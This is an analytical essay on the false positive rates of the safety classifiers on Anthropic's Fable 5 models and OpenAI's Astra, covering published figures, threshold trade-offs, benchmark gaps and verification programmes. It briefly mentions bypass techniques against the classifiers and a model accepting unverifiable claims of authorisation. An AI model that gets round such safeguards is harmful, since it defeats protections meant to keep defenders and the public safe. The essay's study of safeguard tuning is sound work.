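Researchers can't download the classifiers a company runs on its own coding assistant, so outsiders learn about false positives from the company's announcements, benchmark scores and users' complaints. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case because Anthropic changed the model's classifiers several times in 2026 and published a figure with most of the changes. The figures all measure different things, and none is a false positive rate.

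### Fable 5 from June to November

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it presumably describes testing and early customers, not the general public.

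That version was available only briefly before Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June in response to US export controls. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, trained to block a technique that outside researchers had reported for getting around the old safeguards. According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not quantify the increase in its announcement. It classes debugging as a benign use that its classifiers are not meant to block, so these flags are clearly false positives under its own rules, whereas the correct label for a port scanner is open to doubt.

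On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before.

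| Date in 2026 | Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | under 5% | sessions with any fallback, on all subjects |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | none | benign coding requests flagged "more often" |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | about 85% fewer | biology-related fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | about 60% fewer | cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
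| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer | blocked requests in early tests |

Multiplying the last two figures does not establish that Fable 5.2 interrupts programmers 82% less often than Fable 5 did. The September figure counts interventions per session in one product, while the November figure counts requests in a test whose mix of subjects may be very different from that of a day of programming.

### Why a share of sessions is not an FPR

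The Hacker News (2026) noted that the figure of under 5% covers every fallback, including the correct ones, so it caps the total disruption and does not measure the false positive rate. A rate averaged over all sessions can also hide a much higher rate in long coding sessions. Suppose a service has 900 chats of 5 requests each and 100 coding sessions of 200 requests each, or 24,500 requests in all. Fifty of the coding sessions contain one flag each, and 20 of those flags are correct. The service can truthfully report that only 5% of its sessions involve a fallback, but half of the coding sessions do, and 30% of the coding sessions contain a false flag. The false positive rate per request is about 0.12%.

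The conversion also works in the other direction. If errors are independent and every session has n requests, a session share of 5% corresponds to a flag rate per request of

1 − 0.95^(1/n).

That is 0.51% for sessions of 10 requests and 0.026% for sessions of 200, a twentyfold difference for the same published figure. Anthropic did not publish the distribution of session lengths with it, so nobody outside the company can make the conversion.

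Commentators easily lose track of whether a false positive rate applies to queries or sessions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that safeguards fire roughly 5% of the time on a user's natural set of queries. If this means 5% of queries, the safeguards would interrupt about 40% of sessions with 10 independent queries and nearly all long coding sessions.

### The same update in a chat service and a coding tool

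The same improvement to a classifier can reduce total fallbacks much more in one product than in another. If the biology classifier causes a share b of all fallbacks, cutting its fallbacks by 85% cuts the total by 0.85b. In a hypothetical chat service where people mostly ask about lab results and symptoms, b might be 80%, and total fallbacks would drop by 68%. In a coding tool where b is 20%, they would drop by 17%, which most programmers would hardly notice.

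The shares can mislead too. In the chat service, cybersecurity flags would go from 20% of all fallbacks to about 63%, although their number had not changed. Tracked alone, the breakdown by subject could make the cybersecurity classifier look worse, and the share of sessions with a fallback could make it look better, even though the improvement happened entirely in biology.

An 85% drop in fallbacks also doesn't imply an 85% drop in mistakes. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a flag on a question about a blood test followed the rule then in force. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, wrote new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The classifier may well have become better at telling allowed queries from prohibited ones, as the company claims, but the rules also changed, and the overall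 percentage doesn't separate the two effects.

### What "60% fewer" leaves open

The September figure has the same difficulty, and sources report it differently. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the blog of a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, quotes Anthropic's promise of "around 60% fewer interventions per session" for Claude Code users, but also states that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the reduction in interventions only for "some users".

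Interventions and false positives fall by the same percentage only in special cases. If 70 of 100 interventions are false and 30 are correct, cutting false positives by 60% and keeping all the correct interventions leaves 58, a drop of 42%. For total interventions to fall by 60% while all the correct ones stay, false positives must fall from 70 to 10, or by 86%. Kelly's two statements are therefore compatible only if correct interventions also fell by about 60%, or if there were hardly any to begin with.

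Some of the formerly correct flags probably disappeared because the policy changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers without access to the source are more likely to need. A developer who asks for a security review of a web application would notice fewer interruptions. At least part of that improvement comes from the new rule, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier treats an ordinary bug fix.

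Kelly's baseline, the previous safeguards on Fable 5, could be either the June classifier or the stricter July one. If July's classifier had raised interventions by half, for example, a 60% cut from that level would leave them only 40% below June's. The *System Card* compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, but claims only "significantly fewer" false positives.

Reducing the number of interventions per session also doesn't lower the share of interrupted sessions equally for all users. If flags arrive at random with an average of λ per session, the share of sessions with at least one flag is 1 − e^(−λ). For a user who averages 0.05 flags per session, a 60% cut in flags lowers that share from 4.9% to 2.0%. For a security engineer who averages 2, the same cut lowers it from 86% to 55%, so the engineer still loses the stronger model in more than half of sessions.

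### The safety margin as a choice of threshold

Anthropic's "safety margin" is the band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block on purpose. A wider margin means a lower threshold.

One reason for a margin is that the classifier scores some attacks too low. Another, according to Anthropic, is that many techniques for getting around the safeguards unblock only requests near the threshold, and with a wide margin those requests are still likely to be harmless. According to the 30 June announcement, the bypasses reported up to then were of this kind. A margin can therefore be worthwhile even if the classifier rarely misses an ordinary attack.

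Each further step involves a worse trade-off than the last, as the idealised detector from the discussion of thresholds illustrates. Its scores average 0 for benign requests and 4 for malicious ones. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious.

| Threshold | FPR | Attacks caught | False flags per million requests | Extra false flags per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 4,900 | – |
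| 2.0 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 22,700 | about 320 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 99.4% | 66,700 | about 2,700 |

Whether it is worth interrupting 2,700 programmers to stop one more attack depends on how much harm the attack would have done, which a false positive rate doesn't measure. Anthropic sets a wider safety margin for more capable models. It says Fable 5.1's safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5 because of Fable 5.1's increased cyber capabilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, also reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

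The margin has also made the term "false positive" ambiguous in Anthropic's publications. The July explanation of the safeguards defines false positives as benign prompts that the classifier blocks, and says that a wider margin produces more of them. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 applies the term to uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and describes blocks made "out of an abundance of caution" in a separate sentence. Read strictly, the second definition excludes flags inside the margin, so Anthropic could widen the margin without raising the false positive rate.

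The two kinds of failure look the same from the outside, but they need different repairs. If a benign request is in the margin, Anthropic can stop flagging it by raising the threshold, with a known increase in missed attacks. If the classifier gives a harmless device driver the same score as a working exploit, no acceptable threshold can separate them, and the developers need better training data.

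### Anthropic's test on defensive coding

The *System Card* describes the closest thing to a measured false positive rate for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are a cascade of a probe and a trained language model, like the one Cunningham and colleagues described. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks in the training data because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. Anthropic then measured how much of this traffic each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In another test, which used real searches for vulnerabilities in source code, Fable 5.1 again blocked less than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 had at launch, but Anthropic considers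 that difference likely to be noise.

These tests have an advantage over CyberSecEval 2 and XSCode because their requests come from people at work rather than from someone trying to write tricky prompts. But the sample contains only traffic that already looked related to cybersecurity, so it would rarely include other code, such as graphics code, that happens to contain a suspicious word. July's complaints were largely about such code. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the benign labels. If that model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will label some harmless sessions as suspicious and remove them from the benign set, which makes the block rate look too low.

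A detector can always block fewer benign requests by catching fewer attacks, so its results on attacks matter too. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's collection of harmful cyber requests, but that test is too easy to detect a small loss of recall. The model also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. This is better evidence that the lower block rate didn't come from weaker protection, although Anthropic ran that test itself.

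### Benchmark scores with two levels of safeguards

Fable and Mythos, released as a pair, allow an unusual comparison because they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Kelly. Both configurations had safeguards, but those on Mythos were more permissive.

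The gap gives a lower bound on the share of tasks the stricter safeguards affected. If they interfere with a share s of the tasks, and this lowers the model's success rate on those tasks from p to q, the score falls by s(p − q). Since p − q can't exceed 1, a fall of 5.1 points requires interference in at least 5.1% of the tasks. The true share is probably higher, because the model fails some tasks anyway and Opus 4.8 can solve others after a fallback. For example, if interference lowers the success rate on those tasks by 30 points, it must have affected 17% of all tasks.

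This is stronger evidence of disruption than any complaint, but it doesn't give an FPR. Terminal tasks can include security exercises that the policy forbids for general users, and flagging those is correct. Random variation between runs could also explain some of the 5.1 points. For the next version, the gap is only 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of scientific tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Either the newer classifiers interfere less or scientific work triggers them less often, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

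The safeguards are supposed to interfere with tests of offensive skill. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all of the company's cyber capability tests. Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5.1's place, so the results were almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8's own. A company that uses public security benchmarks to compare models would therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 when it tested Fable 5.1.

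### What users reported

Commercial customers complained as well as individuals. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. He sees many customers' experiences, so his account is more informative than one user's complaint, but his business also benefits when customers spread their requests over several models. He gave no rate and didn't distinguish false flags from correct ones.

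Reports by individual developers are weaker evidence of how common false positives are, but they give a better idea of what triggers the classifier. it-daily collected accounts of fallbacks on routine programming, including one request to scan source code for unused lines. Developers who worked in C, C++ and Rust, or whose code referred to the Windows programming interface Win32, seemed to be affected most. Words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" reportedly triggered a block or a fallback.

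Two of those words have innocent technical uses. In Rust, `unsafe` is a keyword that marks code in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks, and a hook is a place where one program lets another insert its own code. A classifier that reacted to the words themselves would repeat the shortcut that *False Sense of Security* found in probes. But the reports fit another explanation equally well. People who exploit memory errors also work mostly in C and C++, so the classifier may have learned that such low-level code resembles exploit code, whatever words it contains, in which case renaming a variable would not prevent the false positive.

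Hyrax (2026), the blog of another software vendor, relays an account from a user named Famulare in which the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of the system prompt triggered the classifier, rather than anything typed in a request. The account is plausible because Anthropic's checks do cover connected tools, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If it is right, the errors are strongly correlated, because a coding assistant sends the same tool names with every request. A team that had named an internal tool "exploit-tracker" could trigger the classifier all day, while a team with a blander name for the same tool never noticed it.

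These accounts have a selection problem, since people rarely post about sessions without a fallback. A hundred complaints could come from two hundred users or from a hundred thousand. The posts also rarely include the whole text that the classifier read. A developer could produce much better evidence by sending each of a few dozen requests twice, once with the suspicious word and once with a neutral one. These pairs would show whether the word caused the flag, but not how often programmers encounter such flags. Anthropic advises users that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. This suggests that at least some verdicts depend on wording, although an edit can also remove something that deserved a flag.

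The blogger thezvi calls the launch safeguards overeager but defends the decision to release Fable 5 with them. He argues that users compared Fable 5 with an imaginary version without false positives, when the practical alternative was no access to Fable at all. A user whom the classifiers send back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases is better off than one who has Opus 4.8 all the time. This is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic should not have released Fable 5 in this form. It is a weaker defence of any particular threshold, since Anthropic could have released the same model with a somewhat narrower margin. It also offers little to people whose work falls almost entirely inside the margin, because they get Opus 4.8 for most tasks and have to deal with the interruptions as well.

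### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI has also warned of false positives without publishing a rate. On 1 September, it described the safeguards for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. According to the post, which Kelly quotes, the safeguards may mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including long-running agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend".

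Under the rerouting that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex, a flagged request went to GPT-5.2, so the programmer still got an answer. A task that Astra's monitoring pauses on the API stops instead. This hardly matters for a short question, but stopping an agent in its fifth hour of work may waste most of the run or leave a database half converted. The same false positive rate can therefore do much more harm when tasks are paused than when requests are rerouted.

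OpenAI's warning covers false alarms about users who seem to be attempting a cyberattack and about agents that seem to be exceeding their authority. Both kinds stop the programmer's task, so a false positive rate based on stopped tasks on Astra would combine the errors of two detectors with different purposes, rather than measure a misuse classifier alone.

Kelly presents the two announcements as opposite adjustments, with Anthropic loosening its safeguards and OpenAI tightening them. That may be right, but it doesn't show which company flags more harmless code. Anthropic started from an exceptionally cautious setting, so even after a 60% reduction its rate could still be higher than OpenAI's increased rate. No public test has run the same benign repositories through both services, and Google hasn't published a false positive rate for its deployed Gemini probes.

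### Verified access

Both deliberate and accidental false positives heavily affect people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's main remedy is its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users less restrictive safeguards. A similar programme exists for the life sciences.

The programme addresses a problem that a better classifier can't solve, which is that the prompt and code don't show whether a system's owner has authorised the work. Anthropic's policy blocks penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development for general users because these activities look the same with or without that authorisation. Users could state that they have permission, but so could attackers, and the *System Card* notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A check outside the conversation is much harder to fake, and because attacks should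 be rarer among the people who pass it, Anthropic can justify a higher threshold for them.

To join the programme, users must apply, have their identity and work reviewed, and accept a restricted choice of models. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic recommended that security professionals use Opus 5 through the programme, because the programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1. By Kelly's account, access to Mythos 5.1 was at first restricted to a set of US organisations, so defenders elsewhere could meet every requirement and still be limited to the less capable Opus 5. By November, Anthropic listed Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models for which security teams could apply.

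Teams that handle confidential code face another problem, with or without verification. From June, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability. Anthropic said this was partly to identify and reduce false positives, so users were in effect giving up some privacy to improve the classifiers. By November the company was preparing a system that keeps the monitored data on the customer's own infrastructure. Hyrax mentions a related problem for regulated firms. If a firm's policy names Fable 5 as the approved model for some task, a fallback to Opus 4.8 may break the policy even when the answer is just as good. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then they have to deal with each flag themselves.

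Verification helps the developers in it-daily's accounts much less. On its help page, Anthropic invites applications from people whose use has a legitimate defensive purpose. A penetration tester can easily describe such a purpose, but someone who wants to delete unused lines from a Rust program has no security work to describe and would be asking permission for something the policy already allows. The only real remedy for that person is a classifier with fewer false positives on ordinary code.

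A successful programme would also lower the published flag rates without improving the classifier for anyone outside it. The detector in the earlier example flags 0.2% of ordinary requests and 10% of security work, so its overall FPR is 0.40% when security work makes up 2% of benign traffic. If half of that work moves to verified accounts with their own safeguards, the FPR on the remaining traffic drops to about 0.30%. A company could then report that its FPR had fallen by a quarter, even though the Rust programmer would be flagged as often as before.
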